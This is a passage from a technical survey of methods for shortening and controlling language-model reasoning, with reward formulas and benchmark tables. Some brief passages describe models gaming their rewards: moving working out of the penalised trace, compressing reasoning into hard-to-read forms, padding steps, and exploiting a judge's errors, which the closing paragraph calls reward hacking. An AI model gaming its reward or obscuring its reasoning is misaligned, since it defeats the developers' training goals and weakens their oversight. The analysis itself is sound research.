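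$$\Phi = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln \pi(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability for token $y_i$, given the question $x$ and the earlier tokens. A trace whose three tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 scores −0.14. If the middle probability were 0.4, the score would be −0.38. A higher score means the model assigned the tokens higher probabilities on average.

With two partial traces in play, the setting that Huang and colleagues mostly used, the algorithm runs as follows:

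1. For each of the two partial traces, the model writes four different versions of the next reasoning step. This gives eight extended traces.
2. If one of the eight ends with the end-of-thinking marker, the algorithm accepts it as finished.
3. If none does, the algorithm keeps the two with the highest $\Phi$ and returns to the first step.
4. Once it has a finished trace, the model writes the answer, taking the most probable token each time.

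If the search reaches a maximum number of steps, the algorithm adds the marker itself.

Huang and colleagues first tested a version that searches one token at a time. They used DeepSeek's distilled seven-billion-parameter model, four partial traces and 100 problems from MATH-500.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random sampling | 84% | 3,419 |
| Search that ranks traces by their newest token only | 79% | 2,129 |
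| Search that ranks traces by $\Phi$ | 92% | 2,609 |

Searching with $\Phi$ produced shorter traces and eight more correct answers. Ranking by the newest token alone made responses even shorter but less accurate, so stopping sooner can't by itself explain the gain in accuracy.

The experiments are weaker evidence that models can detect when to stop. Eight continuations give the model eight chances to write the end marker. If each independently has a 5% chance of ending there, at least one will do so 34% of the time. The search would therefore shorten traces even if the model stopped at random. Random stopping probably wouldn't raise accuracy, but a preference for more probable lines of reasoning might. The results don't distinguish that preference from an ability to detect when the reasoning is complete.

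The search also fails to save computation. It writes eight versions of nearly every step and keeps one in the final trace, so producing a response half as long can still take several times as many tokens. Users might get their answers sooner if the server generates the versions in parallel.

Huang and colleagues therefore also use SAGE during training, so that the model learns to write the shorter traces without a search. For each problem, two of the eight attempts come from SAGE and the other six from ordinary sampling. The rest of the training stays the same. They call the combinations SAGE-GRPO and SAGE-GSPO, after the algorithms they modify. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

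| Training | AIME 2025: accuracy | AIME 2025: tokens | MATH-500: accuracy | MATH-500: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 18,342 | 94.4% | 5,640 |
| GRPO | 66.6% | 13,981 | 93.6% | 4,470 |
| SAGE-GRPO | 66.6% | 10,052 | 95.0% | 3,015 |
| GSPO | 66.2% | 14,082 | 94.6% | 4,342 |
| SAGE-GSPO | 66.0% | 9,183 | 94.4% | 2,753 |

SAGE-GSPO halved the AIME responses from 18,342 tokens to 9,183, while accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Ordinary GSPO accounts for 4,260 of the 9,159 tokens saved, and the SAGE attempts account for the rest, a little over half.

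Huang and colleagues say that the method improves reasoning ability as well as efficiency, though this describes their smaller models better. The score of DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025 rose from 20.9% to 27.1% with SAGE-GSPO, but Qwen3-8B's scores on four mathematics tests changed little, by between −1.3 and +0.6 points. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model took 30.2 hours with SAGE-GRPO and 27.1 hours with plain GRPO.

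## Training models to reason more briefly

Search methods and cut-offs do not change a model's tendency to reason at length, so the software has to apply them to every request. Further training can make shorter reasoning the default. Most training methods use the same kind of reinforcement learning that made the reasoning long, but with a reward that takes length into account.

### Three reward designs

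The simplest design is a hard limit. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, kept the outcome reward but cut every training attempt off after $L$ tokens before scoring it:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the first } L \text{ tokens contain a correct final answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A correct answer that comes after the cut-off gets no reward. The prompt includes the limit, so the model can plan for it.

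Another design puts a target length in the prompt. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added "Think for $n$ tokens" to each training problem, choosing $n$ at random between 100 and 4,000. For a response of $\ell$ tokens, the reward is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n - \ell|$$

The first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is 0.0003. This version, L1-Exact, penalizes responses that are too short as well as those that are too long. A second version, L1-Max, treats $n$ as a maximum:

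$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \text{clip}(\alpha(n - \ell) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1)$$

Clipping keeps the value between 0 and 1. A correct answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5, a shorter one earns more, and one slightly over the limit still earns something.

The third design compares attempts at the same problem. The Chinese company Moonshot AI describes it in *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the technical report on its model of that name. If the shortest attempt has $\ell_{\min}$ tokens and the longest $\ell_{\max}$, attempt $i$ gets

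$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

Training adds $\lambda_i$, multiplied by a weight, to the reward for each correct attempt. For wrong attempts it uses $\min(0, \lambda_i)$ instead, so they can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short.

Suppose three correct responses have 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 tokens. Their length terms are 0.5, 0.25 (0.5 − 1,000/4,000) and −0.5 (0.5 − 1). The table compares the total rewards under all the designs, with a limit of 4,000 tokens for ThinkPrune, a target of 2,000 for L1 (using the same $\alpha$ in both versions) and a weight of 1 for the Kimi reward.

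| Response | ThinkPrune | L1-Exact | L1-Max | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Correct, 5,000 tokens | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.5 |

If short wrong responses also received the bonus, the wrong 1,000-token response would receive a reward of 0.5, the same as the correct 5,000-token one. On a problem that the model can only solve at length, a quick guess would then receive as much reward as a solution.

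Withholding the bonus doesn't remove this incentive completely, because the training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If three attempts of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 tokens are all wrong, they receive rewards of 0, 0 and −0.5. The average is −0.17, so both shorter attempts are above average and the update makes them more likely. The model therefore still learns to stop sooner on problems it never solves.

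The Kimi reward also doesn't depend on the absolute size of the differences in length. Correct responses of 1,000, 1,010 and 1,040 tokens get the same length terms as those of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000.

### What each design achieved

Hou and colleagues trained three models on 2,470 past competition problems, lowering the token limit from 4,000 to 3,000 and then 2,000. The averages in the table are for four mathematics tests.

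| Model | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled, 1.5B | 56.8% → 57.4% | 10,355 → 3,574 | 29.4% → 27.1% | 15,484 → 5,631 |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 65.7% → 63.2% | 5,914 → 3,370 | 40.3% → 36.5% | 9,463 → 5,301 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6% → 82.4% | 8,763 → 4,494 | 78.8% → 72.5% | 13,822 → 7,631 |

Only the distilled model kept its average accuracy. The other two lost 2.5 and 3.2 points according to the table, though the paper's introduction describes a slight drop of 2%. The procedure allowed some loss, because Hou and colleagues kept the version with the shortest responses from each stage, provided its accuracy on older AIME problems was no more than a tenth below the original model's.

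The distilled model's result is also less impressive than it looks. DeepScaleR is the same distilled model that other researchers trained further with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 problems, which raised its average accuracy to 65.7% and shortened its responses. The distilled model therefore still had a lot to gain from reinforcement learning of any kind, which may have hidden a loss from shorter reasoning. After ThinkPrune, the two models write responses of about the same length, but DeepScaleR is almost 6 points more accurate.

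Both the final token limit and the way training reaches it can affect results. DeepScaleR scored 61.7% when training went straight to a 2,000-token limit and 63.2% when it reached that limit in stages, with almost the same response length. Training in stages didn't help QwQ-32B. None of the models keeps to its training limit in use. The tests allowed up to 32,768 tokens, and responses to AIME problems still averaged more than 5,000.

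*DLER* (2025) examines another drawback of a hard limit. Early in training, every attempt at about half of the problems earned zero reward, so the group comparison provided no signal for those problems. The signal came mostly from problems that the model could already solve briefly, and the model learned to write even less than the limit allowed. Its responses settled at about 2,000 tokens under a limit of 4,000. *DLER* therefore leaves problems out of the update while they are too easy or too hard. As the model's solutions get shorter, harder problems start to produce some correct answers within the limit and enter training.

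Aggarwal and Welleck trained L1 from DeepScaleR. On mathematics tests, the average length of L1's responses was within about 3% of the requested length, far closer than prompting alone achieved with Qwen3-8B. The 3% is the error of the average, so responses that are too long can cancel out ones that are too short. On general-knowledge, science and law-school admission questions, which L1 was not trained on, the error was 20% to 40%.

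L1's strongest result is at budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, where its accuracy was 20 to 25 percentage points higher than that of the original DeepScaleR when software forced DeepScaleR to answer at the same length. A model trained for a short budget can plan a short solution, whereas forcing an answer often interrupts a long one.

Whether L1 loses accuracy at greater lengths is less clear. L1-Exact scored about 1 point below a version of DeepScaleR trained with a 4,000-token limit and no length target, and L1-Max matched that version. But the original DeepScaleR was trained with a 24,000-token limit, and Aggarwal and Welleck expect, but did not show, that longer training would bring L1 up to its level. They also limited test responses to 8,000 tokens, fewer than the 9,463 that DeepScaleR averaged on AIME when Hou and colleagues let it finish.

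The Korean company Naver later used both L1 rewards on a larger scale. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), it trained its model with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, using the exact-length reward for about 300 steps and then the maximum-length reward for about 100. The large American providers have mostly moved from token budgets to effort settings.

Moonshot reports that responses grew considerably during reinforcement learning and that performance improved as they did. In early experiments, its length reward slowed learning, so Moonshot first trained without it and then switched it on for the rest of training. The report doesn't isolate the effect of this reward.

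In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared all three designs by training models on the same competition mathematics problems. They then measured the models' reasoning on seven decision tasks, such as predicting from medical measurements whether a patient has diabetes. On Qwen3-8B, the hard limit shortened the reasoning by 42% and the Kimi reward by 65%, probably because a hard limit gives no incentive to shorten responses that already fit, while the Kimi reward always favors the shorter of two correct ones. On Olmo3-7B, L1 shortened the reasoning by about 70%, compared with 29% for the hard limit.

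### Why one penalty does not suit every problem

The simplest length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token. If success earns a reward of 1 and the penalty is 0.0001 per token, 4,000 extra tokens lower the reward by 0.4, so they increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of success by more than 40 percentage points.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, with 0.10 subtracted for every 1,000 tokens, and a model solves a hard problem 10% of the time with 1,000 tokens and 45% of the time with 5,000. The average reward is 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 for the short attempts and 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05 for the long ones, so training favors the short attempts even though they succeed less than a quarter as often. A penalty ten times smaller would favor the long attempts, but it would also reward the model for writing 4,000 extra tokens on an easy problem to raise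 its chance of success from 94% to 99%.

Many methods apply the length penalty only to correct answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the standard form, in which a correct response of $\ell$ tokens gets a reward of $1 - \gamma\ell$ and a wrong one gets 0. With $\gamma = 0.0001$, this reward favors long attempts on the hard problem. Short attempts of 1,000 tokens average 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.09, while long ones of 5,000 tokens average 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225. But on problems of medium difficulty, the reward can still favor short attempts that are less accurate. If short attempts succeed 60% of the time and long ones always do, the averages are 0.54 and 0.50, so training pushes the model toward short attempts and lowers accuracy by 40 points.

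The group comparison makes the effect of the coefficient even harder to predict. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are correct, four with 1,000 tokens and four with 5,000. Their rewards are 0.9 and 0.5 if $\gamma = 0.0001$, or 0.99 and 0.95 if $\gamma = 0.00001$. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are 1 and −1 in both cases, because the coefficient cancels out. But if one of the long attempts is wrong, the gap in advantage between short and long correct attempts falls from 2 to 0.12 with the smaller coefficient, so a single mistake can remove almost all of the penalty's effect.

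### Penalties that depend on success

Some methods make the length penalty depend on how often the model solves the problem. *Think Dense, Not Long* compares lengths only among the correct attempts and multiplies the result by the share of attempts that were correct, so the length term has full strength when all eight attempts succeed and a quarter of that when two do. ALP (Xiang et al., 2025) also adjusts the penalty to the model's accuracy on each problem. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) does something similar and also gives −1 to responses that exceed the maximum length, because about 10% of the model's responses were long and repetitive.

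Song and Zheng (2025), in *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, went further and applied the length term only when every attempt at a problem was correct. They first trained a seven-billion-parameter model for accuracy alone, then added the following term in a shorter second stage:

$$\hat{R}_i = R_i + \lambda\left(1 - \frac{\ell_i}{\ell_{\text{limit}}}\right) \quad \text{if all attempts are correct}$$

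Here $\ell_{\text{limit}}$ is the maximum response length. The length term provides a training signal on problems the model always solves, where the outcome reward provides none. By the argument above, the weight $\lambda$ has no effect on the advantages, because the term applies only in groups where $\lambda$ cancels out. Developers therefore don't need to tune $\lambda$, but they also can't use it to reduce the pressure to shorten responses.

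In the second stage, responses became much shorter, while average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 55.3% to 56.1%. Most of the increase came from one test, AMC 2023, so it is safer to conclude only that accuracy didn't fall. However, the condition is so strict that it does nothing about surplus text on a problem the model solves in seven out of eight attempts.

GRPO-λ, by Dai and colleagues (2025), has a looser condition, penalizing length in the groups with the highest success rates. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, extended in later versions), the method is a response to training runs in which accuracy suddenly collapsed, often early on, as responses got shorter.

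The form of the penalty may matter less than the reasoning length it produces. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared several methods on the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the methods it could reproduce showed a similar relation between length and accuracy. Across many combinations of model and test, accuracy rose with length up to a peak and then levelled off or fell. If this holds more widely, a developer should find the right length for a model before choosing a formula to reach it.

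### Credit for parts of a trace

All of these rewards treat a response as a unit. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead divides the penalty among the steps, with most of it falling on those rated least important. The total penalty depends on how far the response exceeds the median length of the correct attempts. In the earlier example, that median would be 2,000 tokens. The 5,000-token response exceeds it by 150%, so its total penalty is 1.5 times a chosen coefficient.

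Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, instead use the answers that a model states along the way. Their method, DASH, looks for phrases such as "the answer is" in each trace and compares each stated answer with the known one. These statements divide the trace into segments. Suppose the right answer is 42, and a trace states 42, confirms it, and then changes to 36. GRPO would discourage the whole trace because the final answer is wrong. DASH treats its parts differently:

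- The text before the first 42 gets a small positive advantage, a tenth of the normal size.
- The confirmation also gets a positive advantage, but further confirmations in a row get less and less.
- The text that leads from 42 to 36 gets a negative advantage, which grows to as much as three times its initial size along the segment.

The method does not require anyone to label the steps, but it works only on problems with a known answer and in traces that state intermediate answers.

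Lee and colleagues trained Nemotron-Nano-4B, an open reasoning model from NVIDIA, and measured its average accuracy on four mathematics tests. Adding DASH to GRPO raised the average from 56.95% to 57.48%, and adding it to Dr. GRPO raised it from 58.13% to 59.45%. Results varied between tests, and on AIME 2025 adding DASH to Dr. GRPO lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 47.5%. A 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model gained more, going from 45.35% with GRPO to 49.48% with DASH.

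Correct traces were longer with DASH than with GRPO and contained about twice as many passages in which the model noticed a contradiction and resolved it. Lee and colleagues also tried a bonus for short correct traces. It left the average score almost unchanged at 56.88%, but the AIME 2024 score fell from 60.5% before training to 58.5%, whereas plain GRPO raised it to 61.8%. The bonus seems to have removed useful self-correction along with unnecessary reasoning, which suggests that reducing harmful second thoughts and saving tokens are partly separate goals.

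### Brevity when quality is a matter of degree

On open-ended requests, a reward model gives graded scores, and a small length bonus can outweigh a small difference in quality. Suppose a reply scores 0.02 above its group's average but gets no length bonus, while the average bonus in the group is 0.05. Its total is 0.03 below average, so training discourages it despite its above-average quality score.

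Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, measured how often GR³, which rescales rewards by relative length, reverses the sign of an advantage. GR³ reversed 11.7% of the signs when the scores were graded, but only 0.3% when they converted the same scores to pass or fail.

Their alternative, QGLAS, calculates the advantages from quality alone and adds the length bonus afterwards:

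$$\tilde{A}_i = A_i + \lambda_g h_i$$

The bonus factor $h_i$ is above zero only if the reply is better than its group's average and shorter than the average length of those better replies. The bonus never reduces a positive advantage and never applies to a negative one, so it cannot change an advantage's sign. The weight $\lambda_g$ is larger when the better replies are close in quality, so brevity counts most in those groups.

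QGLAS was tested on instruction following, difficult chat requests and creative writing, with each method in the comparison adjusted to save about 30% of the tokens. GRLC in the table is a method from NVIDIA that adds length adjustments to the reward.

| Training | Qwen3-4B: score | Qwen3-4B: tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash: score | GLM-4.7-Flash: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 3,792 | 43.0 | 6,571 |
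| Quality only | 32.0 | 4,207 | 60.3 | 7,199 |
| GR³ | 29.2 | 2,824 | 55.1 | 4,780 |
| GRLC | 29.1 | 2,877 | 54.8 | 4,935 |
| QGLAS | 32.3 | 2,845 | 60.0 | 4,904 |

QGLAS kept nearly all of the average gain while using about a third fewer tokens, including reasoning tokens. Despite the average gain, GLM-4.7-Flash's instruction-following score fell from 53.0 to 40.1 with quality-only training and to 39.0 with QGLAS, so the loss came from the quality training itself. The gains were in chat and creative writing, which another language model judged.

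### How length training goes wrong

Response length can become unstable in either direction, even without a length penalty. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. With GRPO and an outcome reward, its responses shrank almost to nothing over 400 training steps. When they added a reward for meeting criteria for reasoning quality, the responses grew uncontrollably, because a longer trace can satisfy more criteria.

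Adding a length penalty to the second reward kept the length stable. The penalty was about 0.0006 per token, six times as large as in the earlier example. A penalty this large was feasible because the reasoning was meant to be only a few hundred tokens long. On one test, the untrained model scored 65.2%, the one whose reasoning had collapsed 75.2%, the one with runaway growth 77.2% and the stable one 78.0%. The model whose reasoning had collapsed still gained 10 points. Many of these questions depend on hearing the recording correctly, and written reasoning may help little with that. Increasing the penalty by a third lowered the score to 77.2%, so the penalty needs careful tuning.

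A model can also lower its penalty without taking fewer steps. Yu and colleagues count only tokens in the reasoning trace, so a model would avoid the penalty if it moved its working into the answer, as a small model did in tests by Ding and colleagues. ThinkPrune and the Kimi reward close this loophole by counting the whole response. None of these rewards distinguishes taking fewer steps from writing the same steps in fewer tokens, for example by using abbreviations, bare equations or a more compact language. A token penalty could push a model towards these denser forms, which would save money but could make the reasoning harder to read.

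Training models to reason more briefly lowers accuracy most on hard problems. ThinkPrune lowered QwQ-32B's score by 1.3 points on MATH-500 and by 6.3 on AIME 2024. All five versions that Hou and colleagues trained, with different length limits, scored lower on AIME than the original model, so the loss is unlikely to be chance. Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 shows a similar pattern. Its short-reasoning version scored 94.6% on MATH-500, compared with 96.2% for the long-reasoning version, but only 60.8% on AIME, compared with 77.5%. Moonshot used several techniques to make the short version, so the drop can't all be attributed to its length penalty.

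Training on mathematics can also disturb a model's behavior elsewhere. Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked each model the same question ten times and counted how often it gave its most common answer. For Olmo3-7B on the diabetes task, this fell from 99.4% to 83.5% after one version of L1 training. The effect wasn't uniform, and on a task about breast cancer Qwen3-8B became more consistent, rising from 84% to between 90% and 95%. (Consistency also affects how far the reasoning helps a reader predict the model's answers, which is a separate question.)

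### Training on shorter examples

Developers can also train a model to imitate short traces instead of using a length reward. They collect several solutions to each problem, keep the shortest correct one, and train the model to predict its tokens, as in distillation. Hassid and colleagues, who found that the shortest of several attempts is usually the most accurate, trained versions of a model on short, long and randomly chosen traces. The version trained on short traces performed best.

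Fine-tuning on the shortest correct trace for each problem is simpler and more predictable than reinforcement learning, because no reward can drive the length to zero. But this selection favors lucky guesses and solutions that skip a check, and problems with no correct trace drop out of the training set. The remaining examples are mostly easy, so the model may learn from them to be brief on hard problems too.

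### Savings at equal accuracy

The best evidence that training can greatly shorten responses without reducing accuracy comes from models that had previously had little reinforcement learning. ThinkPrune cut the length of the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses by 65%, and GR³ cut the length of the seven-billion-parameter version's responses by more than half on MATH-500. Accuracy rose slightly in both cases. Some of that gain probably came from the additional training, so these results don't show that the removed text was useless.

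Models that developers had already trained thoroughly with reinforcement learning lost accuracy when further training shortened their responses by similar amounts. DeepScaleR and QwQ-32B lost 2.5 to 3.2 points on average, with responses 43% to 49% shorter. Qwen3-8B lost only 1.3 points on AIME when SAGE-GSPO halved the length of its responses. That is less than half a problem on a test of 30, so it may well not reflect a real loss. These models have at most 32 billion parameters, and similar before-and-after comparisons for the strongest commercial models are not public.

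Avoiding such losses in accuracy takes many tokens. On AIME, the original QwQ-32B used 6,191 more tokens per problem than the shortened version and solved 6.3 more problems per hundred, or about 98,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer. On MATH-500, it used about 164,000 extra tokens for each one.

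## Controlling what the reasoning steps say

Besides the length of the reasoning, a user may want to control its language, its format and the method it follows. Models follow instructions about these properties far less often in the reasoning than in the answer, probably in large part because an outcome reward ignores the steps. According to DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero's training constrained the reasoning only by requiring it to appear between two markers. When DeepSeek later trained R1 to be helpful, the reward model scored only the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning. A model can therefore earn the full reward while ignoring an instruction about its steps.

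### Instructions inside the reasoning

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap with 300 questions, mostly in mathematics and science. Each came with one instruction: reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set phrase, use JSON (a structured data format), write only in capitals, or use no commas. Software checked whether the trace complied. For comparison, the researchers also had the models write out reasoning in the answer under the same instruction.

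On average, six open models followed the instruction in 15.6% of traces and 57.3% of answers. The best, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, followed it in 25.0% of traces and 78.7% of answers. No model reasoned in JSON or in capitals. All six did better on language instructions, scoring at least 27%, but 14 of those 52 instructions asked for English, so a model that always reasons in English would score 27% even if it ignored the instructions.

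Obedience was also lower on harder sets of questions. The average correlation between a model's accuracy and its obedience was 0.78, though each correlation was calculated from only five sets. Telling a model that its reasoning had broken the rule and letting it try again raised obedience by about 17 points, but every model stayed below 45%.

These scores are for models from 2025, and retraining has since raised them considerably. In a first attempt, Kwon and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 238 of its own traces, rewritten to comply. Compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. With more training, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%.

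Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, used more varied instructions, such as reasoning by elimination or in the voice of Albert Einstein. They rewrote about 1,000 of R1's traces to follow these instructions and trained six smaller models on the rewritten traces. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with simple checkable instructions, Qwen3-8B's rate of following instructions in the trace rose from 39% to 76%. Its rate in the answer fell from 87% to 47%, but they restored it to 86% by switching to a second set of trained weights when the answer began. Its accuracy on mathematics problems with instructions attached fell from 41% to 23%, and they couldn't restore it. They see this as an inherent trade-off between reasoning well and following instructions, though they say their small training set may have made it worse.

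### Correcting a trace where it goes wrong

A method from November 2026 does much better. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, change only the few tokens where a trace breaks the instruction. Suppose the instruction is to reason in Chinese and answer in English:

1. The model starts reasoning, and its first word is English.
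2. An editor finds this first violation and replaces it with a minimal piece of Chinese. The editor is a script for simple rules and GPT-5 for harder ones.
3. The model continues from the corrected text. If it slips again, the editor steps in again, up to ten times. In one example the model went on to write its answer in Chinese as well, so the last edit restored the English.
4. Training makes the replacement tokens more likely. A second term keeps the model's own continuations close to those of the original model.

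Training mainly reduces $-\log \pi(y^\star \mid s)$, averaged over the edits, where $s$ is the text up to the violation and $y^\star$ is the replacement. Replacements have fewer than two tokens on average. In the offline version, all the edits come from traces that the original model wrote, while in the online version the model keeps writing new traces during training, so the edits correct the mistakes it currently makes.

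The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B. The new instructions are of kinds not used in training, such as comparing two approaches before choosing one. The last column shows accuracy on 400 olympiad-level problems.

| Training | Six trained instructions | New instructions | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| Imitating complete GPT-5 responses | 92% | 63% | 43% |
| GRPO, rewarding compliant traces | 64% | 30% | 60% |
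| Edits, offline | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| Edits, online | 97% | 34% | 59% |

The model never learned to reason in JSON with GRPO. It never did so before training, so presumably every attempt earned zero and the group comparison had nothing to reinforce. An edit still provides a training signal in this situation because it contains the text the model should have written. Imitating GPT-5 also worked for the instructions, but it lowered the model's score on the olympiad problems by 18 points. The online version outperforms the offline one on the trained instructions but falls far behind it on new ones, so the 97% does not measure how well the model follows instructions in general.

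Yakovleva and colleagues removed the instruction before they measured accuracy on olympiad problems, whereas Puerto and colleagues left it in. The newer result shows that a model can learn to follow such an instruction and keep most of its skill, but not how much accuracy it loses on a problem while following it. The olympiad scores therefore don't refute the trade-off that Puerto and colleagues describe.

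A model may fail to keep to a method even when it knows the method and is told to use it. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models that read images had to follow a winding path. As the windings became denser, the models drifted from following the path step by step to reconstructing its overall shape. Including the step-by-step procedure in the prompt didn't stop this, although the models could describe nearly the same procedure themselves.

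### The language of the reasoning

The language of the reasoning steps is the best-studied case, because DeepSeek encountered language mixing early. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one trace. DeepSeek attributes this to the pretrained model, which had learned mostly from text in those two languages.

For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the trace in the target language}}{\text{all words of the trace}}$$

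Training adds the share of words in the target language to the other rewards, so a correct trace with 95% of its words in that language earns 0.15 more than a correct one with 80%. The *DeepSeek-R1* report says that this reward slightly lowered performance, and that DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable traces. In a later test by Kwon and colleagues, R1 followed every instruction about language and none about JSON or capitals. This fits the idea that models follow instructions about behavior that training has rewarded, although one model is weak evidence.

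DeepSeek optimised R1 for Chinese and English only, and the model may reason in English when the question is in another language. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) tried to make models like R1 reason in the user's language, both by prompting and by training on 100 to 250 examples. Both methods brought the traces closer to the requested language but clearly lowered accuracy, and prompting did the most harm on complex tasks. Accuracy probably fell because the models had been trained on much less reasoning in those languages.

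*Think Natively* (2025) tries to reduce the loss with two rewards, one for staying in the user's language and one for matching the model's English reasoning on the same problem. The second reward is meant to help the model carry over steps it can already produce in English.

Scores for language control also depend on what the researchers count. DeepSeek's reward uses the share of words in the target language, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses the share of text in that language, identified sentence by sentence, and Kwon and colleagues pass or fail the whole trace. If the target is French, a trace that is 90% French could score well on the first two measures and fail the third. Online edits brought Qwen3-32B to 99% on the third, strictest measure, but Yakovleva and colleagues didn't report its accuracy while it reasoned in other languages, so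 it is unclear whether the accuracy loss found in 2025 has shrunk.

### Whether reasoning makes the answer less obedient

Reasoning also affects how well the answer follows instructions. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to reason step by step before responding to the IFEval prompts. Compliance fell in all but one of the models, dropping from 75.2% to 59.0% in Llama-3-8B. Reading the responses, they found that reasoning helped with structure, such as valid JSON, and with unusual requests, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model focused on content and broke a simple rule, or added a helpful remark after the phrase that was supposed to come last.

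They also found that models paid less attention to the instruction while writing an answer if they had reasoned first. This may be part of the cause, but attention is a share of a fixed total, so the instruction's share will tend to fall whenever there is more text. Their best general remedy, a classifier that decides when to reason, recovered much of the loss, but 10 of the 13 models with published scores would have done better still by never reasoning.

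Most of those models weren't reasoning models. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 reasoning models on 420 mathematics problems with one to three instructions each. The best at following them, Qwen3-14B, followed all the instructions on 50.7% of the problems. In a training experiment, the researchers raised the limit on response length from about 1,000 tokens to 8,000. The model's mathematics score rose from 28.7% to 39.8%, but its instruction-following score fell from 19.1% to 14.3%. Repeating the instruction at the end of the trace raised Qwen3-32B's instruction-following score from 43.8% to 59.3% but lowered its accuracy from 70.0% to 63.8%.

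Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, made a cleaner comparison by running the same Qwen3 weights on IFEval with thinking on and off. Thinking lowered the share of prompts with every instruction followed by only 0.6 to 3.5 points, depending on the model's size, but 10% to 20% of the prompts changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass. Thinking helped with instructions that need planning across the whole answer, such as counting or structure (+5.3 points), and hurt those that need an exact local form (−8.5 points). Among answers of similar length with and without thinking, the 8.5-point loss shrank to about 2 points, so longer answers account for much of the harm.

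Senthil Kumar sorted the instructions into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split is partly circular for those models. But it also appeared in four of Tencent's Hunyuan models, whose results played no part in the sorting. With thinking, they gained 11 to 20 points on planning and lost 5 to 10 on exact form. Overall, thinking made three of them slightly better at following instructions and left the fourth unchanged.

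The loss is therefore not an inevitable result of reasoning. DeepSeek's own scores also support this. R1-Zero, which was trained with only rule-based rewards, passed 46.6% of the IFEval prompts, and R1 passed 83.3% after further training on examples and human preferences.

### Why rewarding individual steps is hard

When training rewards only the result, an obvious remedy is to reward good steps too, but a trace has no natural division into steps. Suppose a judge gives each sound step 1 point and each faulty step 0. If training adds up the points, a model can earn more by splitting one step into two or by restating what it knows. If training takes the average, a trace with four sound steps and one error scores 0.8, and adding five trivially true remarks raises it to 0.9. Taking the lowest score prevents both tricks but penalizes a wrong turn that the model later corrects.

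Someone also has to label the steps, and people are slow to label traces of thousands of tokens. OmegaPRM, one of the automatic methods that Yakovleva and colleagues review, looks for the first error by having the model continue from different points in a trace. If continuations succeed from one point but fail from a later one, the error probably lies between them. This takes many extra runs, and it can locate the error wrongly because a model may recover from a mistake or fail after a sound step.

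A judge trained on such labels makes mistakes of its own, and reinforcement learning favours text that scores well because of those mistakes. This is called reward hacking. DeepSeek used no learned reward models on reasoning tasks, for either answers or reasoning steps, partly because of reward hacking and partly because of the resources needed to retrain them. It had no alternative for general requests, so it used the preference reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because it found that longer use could lead to hacking.

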